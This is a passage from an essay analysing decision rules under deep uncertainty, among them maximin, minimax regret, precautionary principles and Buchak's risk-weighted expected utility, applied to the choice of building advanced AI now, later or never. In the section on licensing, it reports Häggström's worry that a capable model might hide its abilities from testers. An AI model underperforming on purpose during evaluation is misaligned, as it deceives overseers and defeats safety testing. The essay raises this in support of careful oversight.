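In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues that it is extremely irrational to let a possible outcome determine a choice regardless of how unlikely it is. He imagines a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers Chicago.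 By the same reasoning she could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

To get this result, he has to assume that she could die in the near future only in a plane crash. If a taxi could also kill her on the way to work in New York, both jobs have death as their worst outcome, and maximin favours neither. Bostrom's and Harsanyi's objections therefore come from the same weakness. In matters of life and death, maximin gives either an extremely strict answer or none, depending on which remote dangers people list.

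Savage also objects that maximin can make evidence useless. A man owns a ladder that may be defective. He would lose 1 unit of utility by replacing it. By using it, he would gain 1 if it is sound and lose 10 if it is defective, so under maximin he replaces it. Suppose he can first run a free test that passes every sound ladder and catches 95% of defective ones. If he uses the ladder only when it passes and replaces it otherwise, his expected loss from a defective ladder is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. That is worse than a certain loss of 1, so under maximin he replaces the ladder whatever the test shows.

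Minimax regret lets him use the test. If he follows the test, his largest regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing away a sound ladder. The difference matters for AI because maximin without background risk would forbid a launch no matter how many safety tests the system passed, as long as the tests could miss something, which would make Bostrom's plan of launching after enough passes pointless.

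### When Rawls thought maximin reasonable

Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who applied maximin to an unusual choice. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing what their own place in it will be. Rawls agreed that maximin is not a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty in general. He gave the example of a choice between one option that pays either 0 or *n* and another that pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the second, which must be wrong once *n* is large enough. When *n* is a million, it means giving up a chance of a million to secure a millionth. Rawls replied that real choices between principles of justice do not include such extremes.

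Rawls borrowed from the economist William Fellner three conditions that make maximin plausible: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on these conditions.

Advanced AI could plainly lead to outcomes that people could hardly accept. It is less clear that the probabilities of those outcomes are unreliable enough to justify maximin. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he also thinks that complete ignorance is rare, and that people can usually defend a range. The worked example's range of 1% to 30% leaves a lot of room for disagreement, but it excludes the tiny probabilities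 that make Harsanyi's examples persuasive. Flying, one of those examples, also differs from AI because we know roughly how often planes crash.

Some economists argue that people always assign probabilities to outcomes, since their choices show how likely they think those outcomes are. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, but that this wouldn't show the dogs know the odds. He also rejects the common objection that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because it assumes that the person can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He accepts the objection when the range of possible probabilities is narrow and low, for example when the risk of disaster is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%.

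The condition that people have little to gain is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. In the worked example, never building AI guarantees nothing, because it leaves a 5% background risk. Even without that risk, it would guarantee 60 and forgo up to 40 more. Sunstein makes the same point about real policy, writing that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure, for example, has no satisfactory minimum to protect.

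Someone who valued survival without AI at 99 out of 100 would meet the condition. But if she ignored background risk, expected value would also rule out building at any risk above 1%. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives reasonable decisions only where it does about as well as expected utility. If she instead valued survival without AI at 60, expected value would permit a risk of up to 40% with no background risk, while maximin would permit none. To defend maximin in that case, she would have to say that even 30%, the top of the range, is not a credible upper limit on *p*.

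Sunstein does not think any simple rule covers the hardest cases. He suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than another, and how much people would lose by avoiding the worse one. Suppose that allowing a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst cause a $10 million loss. Maximin favours a ban, but a regulator who can easily bear the loss should probably reject the ban. A society that followed maximin could also spend everything it has guarding against catastrophes of unknown probability and have nothing left for a very bad event that has a 90% chance of happening.

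He notes that earlier writers offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date. Still, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as well as for pandemics and climate change, when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is hard to reconcile with his own warning about giving up extraordinary gains, unless the measures sacrifice much less than abandoning AI would.

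### Minimax regret in the worked example

Unlike maximin, minimax regret penalizes an option for the benefits it forgoes. To apply it to the worked example, we can treat *p* as the unknown state, which could be anything from 1% to 30%. An option's value in each state is its expected value at that *p*.

| Option | Value if *p* = 1% | Value if *p* = 30% | Regret if *p* = 1% | Regret if *p* = 30% | Largest regret |
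|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 99 | 70 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Build after ten years | 93.6 | 79.9 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Never build | 57 | 57 | 42 | 22.9 | 42 |

Delay has the smallest maximum regret. The largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, because each option's value changes at a constant rate as *p* rises.

For a choice between building now and delay, minimax regret therefore chooses delay when the midpoint of the range is above the break-even risk under expected value. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, derive this result for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating her aggressively, who knows only a range for the probability that she is ill. In the worked example, the midpoint is 15.5% and the break-even risk is 11.2%, so the rule chooses delay. If the top of the range were below about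 21.5%, the midpoint would fall below 11.2% and the rule would choose building now.

Minimax regret doesn't use the best guess. At the best guess of 10%, building now has a slightly higher expected value than delay, so minimax regret, which favours delay, is the more cautious rule here. It can also be less cautious than expected value. Suppose the defensible range is 1% to 20% and the best guess is 15%. Delay then has the higher expected value, 87 against 85, but the midpoint of the range is 10.5%, so minimax regret favours building now. The rule gives the most optimistic defensible estimate as much influence as the most pessimistic one, even if the evidence points mostly towards the pessimistic end.

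People who use this rule would therefore argue mainly about the ends of the range. The choice between building now and delay would depend on whether the highest defensible estimate is 20% or 25%, although few people could say why one limit is more defensible than the other. The choice is easier when the range is very wide. If *p* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the largest regret would be 57 for building now, 43 for never building and 10 for delay. The rule would then select delay, because it does tolerably well at both extremes.

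Savage's best defence of the rule is that it guarantees a limit on loss. If someone with excellent sources insists that another option is better, the person using the rule can reply that, whoever is right, she can lose only so much by her own choice. Savage finds this convincing when the limit is small compared with the possible loss from other serious options. In the worked example, the loss from delay is at most 5.4 points. This is a strong argument for delay over never building, where the loss could reach 42, but a weaker one for delay over building now, where it could reach 9.9.

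Using the rule can also mean ignoring things that people know well. Savage imagines an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence.

Savage, like Wald, allows people to choose at random between options. In the worked example, tossing a weighted coin with a 35% chance of building now and a 65% chance of waiting would lower the largest expected regret from 5.4 to 3.5. But that improvement exists only before the toss. Afterwards, people still face a possible regret of 9.9 if they build or 5.4 if they wait, and a government would struggle to explain why it had left such a decision to chance.

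### When an unwanted option changes the choice

Regret depends on which options are available, which leads to the rule's best-known defect. Suppose again that *p* lies between 1% and 20%. If the only options are building now and delay, the largest regret is 4.6 for building now and 5.4 for delay, so the rule favours building now.

Suppose people could also build a restricted AI that is less useful but carries no risk of catastrophe, and is worth 87 whatever *p* is. At a *p* of 20%, it is the best option, and building now is worth only 80, so the largest regret from building now rises to 7. Delay's largest regret remains 5.4, and the restricted AI's is 12, because building now is worth 99 at a *p* of 1%. The rule now favours delay. Adding the restricted AI reverses the ranking of the other two options, even though nobody chooses it and adding it provides no new information about the danger.

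Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff. He compares someone who follows the rule to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, notices that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. He accepts that the rule therefore can't identify the best option, and regards it as a rule of thumb for when people's judgments of probability are too vague to determine which option is best.

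The defect matters in practice because someone has to draw up the list of options. An official who wanted a delay could get one by adding a proposal that nobody intended to adopt. Maximin can't be manipulated this way because it ranks each option by its own worst outcome.

Savage also reinterprets minimax regret as a way to compromise in a group whose members must act together and value outcomes in the same way, but disagree about probabilities. Each member works out how much worse a proposal is than the option she thinks best, and the group picks the proposal that minimizes the largest of these losses. If the members' estimates of *p* run from 1% to 30%, the calculation is the same as before. The most optimistic member thinks that delay loses 5.4 points and the most pessimistic thinks that building now loses 9.9, so the group waits.

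On this interpretation, Chernoff's objection is less troubling. Savage remarks that it would not be strange if a banquet committee about to choose chicken learned that goose was available and compromised on duck. But he calls the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. One member who estimated the risk at 30% could impose a delay on 99 others who put it at 1%. Members would also have a reason to lie. In a group whose honest estimates ran from 1% to 20%, the most worried member could change the decision from building now to waiting by claiming to believe 22%.

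### Dangers missing from the list

Both rules assume that the list of states is complete. Dominitz and Manski once advised people to list every realistic state and no others, but they came to think this advice was too vague to follow. In their November 2026 paper, they instead give each state a degree of membership in the list, between 0 and 1, and include a residual state for whatever nobody has thought of. Their example is climate policy, where economists have applied minimax regret to six leading climate models, but there is no reason to think that any of the six is fully accurate.

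Degrees of membership, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to one, so someone can take one state more seriously without taking another less seriously. The adapted rule multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree of membership, then minimizes the largest result. For example, someone might list only two states, a *p* of 1% and a *p* of 30%, and give the first full membership. The rule selects delay if the 30% state has a membership above about 0.55. Below that, the weighted regret from building now is less than 5.4, and the rule selects building now.

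Dominitz and Manski find that the same method does not work for maximin. When all values are positive, as in the example, multiplying them by a small number makes a doubtful state look like a terrible one. Every option would score 0 in a state with zero membership, so that state would become the worst case for all of them. Minimax regret avoids this because multiplying a regret by a small number makes it matter less.

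For the residual state, they ask only for limits on how much better or worse one option could turn out than another, not for a prediction of what would happen. Take the range of 1% to 20%, in which building now ranks ahead of delay. Suppose that, for some unforeseen reason, building now could turn out to be certain to kill everyone, while ten years of research would remove the danger completely. Delay would then be worth 94 points more. If waiting could bring no unforeseen harms of its own, a membership of 0.06 for the residual state would be enough to switch the choice to delay.

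Nobody yet knows how to tell a membership of 0.06 from one of 0.03. Dominitz and Manski concede that people may find it hard to put a number on the residual state, and they plan to study whether real decision makers can. The assumption that one option is safe and the other is open to unpleasant surprises matters at least as much. Dominitz and Manski treat the precautionary principle as an assumption of this kind. If the delay might also bring an equally large unforeseen disaster, perhaps one that advanced AI would have prevented, the two options would tie.

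## Precautionary principles

Governments that want a rule for dangers nobody can measure usually turn to a precautionary principle, and seldom adopt maximin or minimax regret by name. Precautionary principles are a family of rules that justify protective action against a serious enough threat before the evidence is conclusive. Much of their appeal comes from past mistakes. Regulators long ignored warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

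### Harm, evidence and response

Most of these rules combine a harm threshold, an evidence threshold and a required response. A lifeguard might clear the water (the response) whenever she sees a fin (the evidence) that could belong to a shark big enough to kill someone (the harm). She would be more cautious if she also cleared the water for jellyfish, and less cautious if she waited until she had identified the shark or only put up a sign.

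Each part affects how much risk people take in the worked example. Suppose the risk from AI is 30%. If the required response is a ten-year delay, the total risk of catastrophe falls to about 16%. A permanent ban would lower it to 5%, and a public warning followed by a launch would leave it at 30%.

The evidence threshold determines which estimate of the danger a regulator acts on. Suppose she wants to stop any launch with more than a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. For one launch, the lowest defensible estimate is 2% or less, the best guess is 10%, and the highest defensible estimate is 30%. She stops the launch if she acts on the best guess or the highest estimate. If she requires even the lowest estimate to be above 2%, she lets the launch go ahead, although the true risk may be as high as 30%.

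Lowering the harm threshold to ten million deaths, for example, would make the rule apply to more AI systems. It might also make the rule apply to a decision to do without AI, since a pandemic on that scale could easily happen during a long wait.

### Three versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

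The Rio version rules out the argument that AI should be built now because nobody has proved it dangerous. A government could still accept the best guess of a 10% risk, calculate that building now is worth 90 points and delaying is worth 89.3, and go ahead. It would be relying on an estimate of the danger rather than on the lack of proof. The Rio version therefore doesn't set a maximum tolerable risk.

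Sunstein considers such a weak rule trivial because everyone already follows it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, and the historical record supports him, since people have often cited a lack of proof to argue against regulating something harmful. Steel also thinks the rule limits how governments may decide. If an agency can act only on a cost-benefit analysis, and the analysis needs probabilities that nobody has, uncertainty will keep it from acting, so under the rule it needs another way to decide.

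A stricter version reverses the burden of proof. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed it at the Wingspread conference in 1998, writing that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". This usually means proving safety to some agreed standard, though critics sometimes take it to mean proving absolute safety, which nobody could do.

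Suppose the standard allows a risk of at most 2%, and the defensible range for *p* is again 1% to 30%. If opponents of AI must prove that the risk is higher than 2%, they fail because 1% is defensible, and AI is built. If developers must prove that the risk is within the standard, they fail because 30% is defensible, and AI is not built. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, even though both sides agree on the standard and the evidence.

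The ten-year delay would not by itself allow the developers to launch. Halving the danger lowers the range to between 0.5% and 15%, and the top of that range is still too high. Research would also have to narrow the range, so a reversed burden of proof can turn a delay into a permanent ban. But it also gives developers a reason to do the research, which a company might prefer to avoid if it could sell its product until somebody proved it harmful.

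The strictest version requires people to prevent any sufficiently grave threat. The philosopher Martin Peterson has stated one form of it precisely, as a rule that excludes every act with any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If that level is set just above extinction, the rule has the same problem as maximin, because it excludes all three options in the worked example or, if only dangers from AI count, every option except never building.

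| Version | Harm threshold | Evidence threshold | Required response | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Permits all three options |
| Proponent must prove safety | Harm to health or the environment | Developers cannot show that the risk is below the standard | No launch until they can | Forbids building now, and forbids building later unless research narrows the range |
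| Grave threats must be prevented | Existential catastrophe | Any chance at all | Reject the option | Permits only never building, or nothing if background risk counts |

### Gardiner's and Steel's thresholds

Gardiner and Steel both try to find thresholds that are strict enough to matter without forbidding everything. Gardiner's core principle applies maximin only when Rawls's three conditions hold and the possible outcomes are "realistic". This fourth condition excludes dangers such as Bostrom's sudden change in the vacuum of space. Gardiner's everyday example of the principle is buying insurance. He thinks people who argue about climate policy mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about the principle.

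Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are realistic dangers, however, so never building AI still doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum in the worked example.

The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that the principle is also unnecessary. He thinks that where it applies, people would make the same choice by treating the unknown possibilities as equally likely and maximizing expected utility. Equal odds may be arbitrary, as Sunstein says, but someone who values survival without AI at 99 and ignores background risk, for example, would reject AI under either rule.

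Steel lets the thresholds vary from case to case but requires proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means people should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

People applying the principle first choose the harm they want to avoid, then the weakest evidence threshold that gives consistent advice. Suppose the harm is existential catastrophe and the threshold is a credible way for it to happen. That threshold forbids building AI, but it also forbids never building it, because without AI there is still a credible way for a pandemic to wipe out humanity. This advice is inconsistent, so they must require stronger evidence.

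If they use the best guess of 10% for *p*, the total risk is 10% for building now, 5.95% for delay and 5% for never building. The lowest threshold that leaves any option open is 5%, and only never building passes. When the threshold is set this finely, Steel's procedure always selects the option with the least risk of catastrophe, just as maxipok does when an OK outcome means survival. Raising the threshold by one percentage point, to 6%, changes the choice from a permanent ban to a ten-year delay, because delay then passes as well and is more efficient, giving up five points instead of 40.

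### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that no serious version of the principle can be a rational decision rule. He proved two theorems, which Stewart restates and extends in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024).

The first theorem concerns a rule under which one act is preferable to another if it is less likely to have a fatal (meaning catastrophic) outcome, and two acts rank equally if they are equally likely to have one. Peterson combines this rule with a condition he calls covariance, that a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible when everything else is equal. He also assumes that people can rank all acts consistently and that they respect dominance.

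Suppose one launch has a 7% chance of causing extinction and a 3% chance of causing permanent servitude, while another has a 3% chance of causing extinction and a 7% chance of causing permanent servitude. Both carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the simple rule ranks them equally. But if servitude is worse than extinction, covariance requires preferring the first launch. Maxipok has the same problem because it treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad.

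A defender of precaution can easily escape by using the severity of the catastrophes to break such ties. Peterson's second theorem is harder to avoid, because its version of the principle applies only when one act is clearly more dangerous. It has four premises:

1. If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that neither chance is negligible and the difference is large enough.
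2. If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of an even better one, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
3. People can compare any two acts, and their rankings form a consistent order.
4. People never prefer an act to one that does at least as well in every state.

The conflict is mainly between the first two premises. Suppose a cautious launch has a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 75% chance of modest success and a 20% chance of great success, while a bold launch has an 8% chance of catastrophe, a 12% chance of modest success and an 80% chance of great success. If catastrophe is worth 0, modest success 60 and great success 100, the cautious launch has an expected value of 65 and the bold one 87.2. Under the first premise, people must still choose the cautious launch if a difference of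 three percentage points is large enough. Under the second, a sufficient improvement in the good outcomes can sometimes compensate for the extra danger.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that the second premise assumes people can weigh catastrophes against ordinary benefits, which a supporter of precaution denies. Steel doubts that anyone could say, except arbitrarily, how much extra danger would exactly offset a better chance of success. Other critics add that Peterson requires people to compare the likelihoods of all outcomes, whereas the principle is meant for cases where they can't.

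Stewart shows that the contradiction remains without these assumptions. To allow for values that people cannot compare, Stewart replaces rankings with choice functions. A choice function picks the acceptable options from a list, and two options can both be acceptable without being equally good. A young man torn between patriotism and pacifism might find it acceptable either to enlist or to refuse, and he might still find both acceptable if offered a small bonus for enlisting.

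To allow for deep uncertainty, Stewart lets people use a set of probabilities, so that one event counts as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every probability in the set. Stewart also weakens the Archimedean condition, which now requires only that there be one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes in which the clearly more dangerous act is acceptable. This directly contradicts the precautionary premise, which makes that act unacceptable, so the argument no longer needs ordering or dominance.

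This answers the critics, but it also makes the theorem less surprising. The theorem shows that people cannot always reject the clearly more dangerous act and also accept it once. A supporter of precaution could reply that it is a strong presumption with exceptions, or that no benefit justifies a clearly greater risk of catastrophe. Anyone who gave the second reply would have to refuse the bold launch even if it cured every disease.

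Under deep uncertainty, the principle in Peterson's second theorem rules out none of the options in the worked example. If *p* is 1%, delay is slightly more dangerous than building now, and if *p* is 30%, building now is much more dangerous. So neither is more dangerous on every defensible estimate, and the same is true of the other two pairs of options. If the lowest defensible estimate rose to 6%, building now would be the most dangerous option on every estimate, and the principle could rule it out.

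### Stewart's alternative

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. People first keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one defensible estimate. From those, they choose the option whose expected value is highest on its own most pessimistic estimate, a rule called maxmin expected utility.

If *p* ranges from 1% to 30%, building now has the highest expected value when *p* is below 11.2%, and delay has the highest when *p* is above it. Both options therefore survive the first step, while never building is eliminated. At a *p* of 30%, building now is worth 70 and delay is worth 79.9, so people wait. If the range were 1% to 10%, only building now would survive the first step.

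The method treats a known risk differently from an uncertain one. If *p* were known to be exactly 10%, people would maximize expected value and build now. Precaution matters only when the best option depends on which estimate is used.

Steel and the philosopher Paul Bartha have explored the opposite order, in which people avoid catastrophe first and maximize expected value second. At the best guess of 10%, this order selects never building, an option Stewart's method rejects at the start. Stewart's order may appeal more to people who already weigh benefits against drawbacks, but it assumes they can at least agree on how good the outcomes are, or on a limited set of views about that.

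### Danger on both sides

The most common objection to precaution is that it forbids everything. Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, calls the strongest forms of the principle incoherent. If any possible risk to health or safety requires regulation, and regulation creates risks, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies the objection to AI, which might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. He argues that policymakers cannot use the principle to determine whether building AI is riskier than not building it.

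One reply is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. This reply works for many products, such as a new food dye, because going without them would not kill millions of people. It is weaker for AI, because going without advanced AI might mean failing to prevent an engineered pandemic.

A second reply is that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. In many, governments had not regulated at all, and most of the rules they did make were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin in the United States. Delays in responding to real dangers had often done serious and lasting harm. This is good evidence of a past bias against precaution, but a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be far more burdensome than a warning label, so these cases are little help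 in judging whether such a ban would be excessive.

Steel's consistency test is a better answer. It requires people to demand stronger evidence when both choices could be catastrophic, until they can distinguish between them. Phillips-Robins objects that this requires probabilities, and that anyone who has them might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis.

Comparing risks is easier than comparing the value of different futures. People can see that a 10% risk from AI exceeds a 5% background risk without deciding whether survival without AI is worth 60 or 95. A precautionary principle can therefore guide people who agree roughly about the dangers but not about the value of different futures. But by following it, they may give up a great deal of value for a small reduction in risk.

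### The price of precaution

Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that each existential risk could swallow all the time and money people have, like a black hole. He sees no obvious place to stop, because another study might always reveal something and the possible loss is so large that it seems to justify any expense. Requiring efficiency doesn't prevent this, since efficiency means reaching a given level of safety as cheaply as possible and leaves open what that level should be.

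Suppose there is no background risk, and every ten years of research halves the danger from AI but reduces the value of the future, initially 100 points, by five points. Starting from a 10% danger, the expected value rises from 90 to 90.25 after the first decade, then falls to 87.75 after the second. After a century, the danger is below 0.01%, but half of the value is gone. People who would accept any loss of value to reduce the danger would keep waiting even then.

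Munthe considers two solutions. One is to look for an option that is "good enough". If there is one, people need a much stronger reason to accept more danger than it involves or to take further precautions. It is hard to say what counts as good enough. Defining it as a compromise between the available options doesn't always work. If everyone already lived for 300 years, a treatment that might add another century wouldn't be worth much danger, but if people lived for only 30 years, even the best treatment available might leave them badly off. Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, though he admits nobody has worked one out.

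His other suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to fix in advance when a precaution will end. People are reluctant to start open-ended projects, and once they start one, they keep finding reasons to continue. A somewhat arbitrary end point would help with both problems. For AI, it would also reduce the risk that a temporary pause became permanent. But a date alone could be dangerous, because if research had made no progress after ten years, the pause would end with the danger as high as before.

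Munthe also compares advocates of work on existential risk to people who attend mass because of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The comparison is most persuasive for dangers with almost no evidence behind them. It is less persuasive for AI, since the lowest defensible probability in the example is 1%, but even a probability of 10% is not enough to determine how much people should give up to reduce the danger.

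### Precaution as law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI as a threat to human survival. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties. An international tribunal advised in 2024 that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, even without scientific certainty. The European Court of Human Rights drew on the precautionary principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess the risks of an industrial site properly. Human rights law matters to their argument partly because existing courts can hear such complaints.

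The argument is strongest as a case for modest duties, such as investigating the danger and cooperating with other countries. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle requires governments to act or only justifies action they choose to take. The principle developed mainly in environmental law, and whether it applies beyond the environment is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a principle of general international law.

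The case for a reversed burden of proof is weaker still. Druzin and colleagues concede that it lacks sufficient international support, though they think it would make sense for AI because developers have most of the information about their systems. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a reversed burden into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, even though it accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant. A government could therefore probably meet its existing duties with serious safety research and regulation, without banning anything.

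### Proposals to stop or license AI

Some proposals for AI go well beyond those duties. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

The statement reverses the burden of proof and sets a demanding standard. Critics of superintelligence would not have to prove that it was dangerous, and a large minority of scientists with doubts could keep the ban in place. The statement gives a condition for ending the ban but no date, so the ban could become permanent if scientists never agreed.

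The ban would forgo fewer benefits than never building advanced AI, because it covers only superintelligence. Suppose people could still build weaker AI that was worth 87 points and carried no risk of catastrophe. Building superintelligence now would then have the higher expected value only if its risk of catastrophe were below 13%. Someone who maximizes expected value might support the ban too, if she thought the risk was higher than that and did not expect it to fall soon.

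Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose putting large collections of advanced AI chips under international monitoring and outlawing research into more powerful AI. They accept that countries might have to use force to uphold the treaty, even by attacking a data center.

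They hardly need a precautionary principle, because they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. At a *p* of 95%, never building is worth 57 points, delay is worth 49.4 and building now is worth 5. People who put the risk at 10% would need a different reason to support such a treaty, and they would also have to consider the danger of war. If enforcing the treaty raised the risk of catastrophe without AI from 5% to more than 10%, Steel's test of consistency would count against it.

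A milder rule would let companies develop advanced models but require a regulator's approval before release. Druzin and colleagues favour this rule, and would withhold approval until developers fully understand the harm a product might do. The rule also reverses the burden of proof, since a company could not release a model just because nobody had shown it was dangerous.

How strict such a law would be depends on what regulators accept as proof. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small, but doubts that current tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation that a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. If regulators agreed with him, they could not approve any model. Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, because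 staff have to use a model to test it.

The risk also adds up with each approval. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would exceed 50% by the 35th release.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins would rather have American agencies estimate costs and benefits, even for threats to human survival. Like the economists Sunstein argues against, he thinks every choice implies probabilities, including a government's choice to do nothing, so he considers deep uncertainty an incoherent idea in practical policy. He thinks a government should make the best estimate it can and improve it as it learns more.

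Like Harsanyi's plane crash example, his example against strict precaution relies on a tiny risk. In it, a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions of people. The strictest version of the principle forbids the drug, but the Rio version would let a regulator approve it.

Phillips-Robins accepts that expected-value calculations have limits. In some models of climate change, extreme outcomes are likely enough to make the expected loss infinite, which would imply spending almost everything to prevent them. A tiny chance of saving humanity can also outweigh the near-certainty of saving thousands of people. He therefore asks agencies to give a plausible argument in words alongside any calculation that depends on very small chances of enormous losses.

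In the worked example, building now has the higher expected value if *p* is 10%, and delaying does if *p* is 12%. Nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. A cost-benefit analysis would make the reasons for a decision easier to check, but officials would still need a way to choose when defensible estimates favor different options.

### The consent of those at risk

Häggström also objects that AI companies have not asked permission from the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking, an objection that would apply even if the companies' calculations were right. He contrasts them with an imagined taxi driver who is waiting with a family at a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers for permission to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

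Doctors need informed consent from each patient, but Häggström doesn't think this rule can simply be extended to everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that affected many people, and technological progress would end. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

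A good expected value does not remove the need for consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. Similarly, a company may not risk people's lives solely because of Bostrom's estimates of how many years they would gain.

Collective consent is still much weaker than a patient's consent, because the people who lose the vote face the danger anyway, and children and future generations have no vote. Someone with a fatal disease might also object that she never consented to a delay. Häggström could answer that withholding a possible cure is different from exposing her to a new danger, and some defenders of precaution hold that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. That answer is more persuasive when a government declines to build AI itself than when it forbids others to.

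Requiring a vote also sets no upper limit on the risk. If a well-informed majority of the world's population chose to build AI at a 30% risk of extinction, that would satisfy Häggström's demand for consent.

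## Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes or pessimistic estimates

Expected value treats a 10% chance of catastrophe as exactly one-tenth as bad as a certain one. Someone who wants to be more cautious, without setting a threshold or looking only at the worst case, can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. This makes sense even if she knows the odds exactly. If she doesn't know them, she can use a pessimistic estimate. In the worked example, expected value narrowly favours building now when the best guess is 10%, but either of these approaches can favour the ten-year delay.

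### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares two careers. Law school gives a student a 99% chance of success worth 1, and music school gives her a 10% chance of success worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both. Music school has the higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99, but Buchak thinks the student could reasonably choose law. She has only one life, and neither the probabilities nor the values determine how much security she should give up for a chance of something much better.

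Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, therefore adds the person's attitude to risk. To apply it, rank an option's outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst. Then take each improvement over the next-worst outcome and multiply it by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the outcomes are worth *v*₁ up to *v*ₙ, and *q*ᵢ is the probability of getting *v*ᵢ or better, the option is worth

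$$\text{REU} = v_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(q_i)\,(v_i - v_{i-1}).$$

The risk function *r* rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If *r*(*q*) is *q*, the formula gives the expected value. If *r*(*q*) is *q*², a 90% chance of an improvement counts as 81% and a 10% chance as 1%. Law school is then worth 0.98 and music school 0.1.

The two launches that illustrated Peterson's theorem can also illustrate the calculation with three outcomes. The cautious launch has a 95% chance of at least modest success, worth 60, and a 20% chance of great success, which adds another 40. Squaring the probabilities makes it worth 0.95² × 60 + 0.2² × 40, or 55.8. The bold launch has a 92% chance of at least modest success and an 80% chance of great success, so the same calculation makes it worth 76.4. Someone who squares probabilities is quite averse to risk, but she still chooses the bold launch, with its extra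 three percentage points of danger, because great success is so much more likely.

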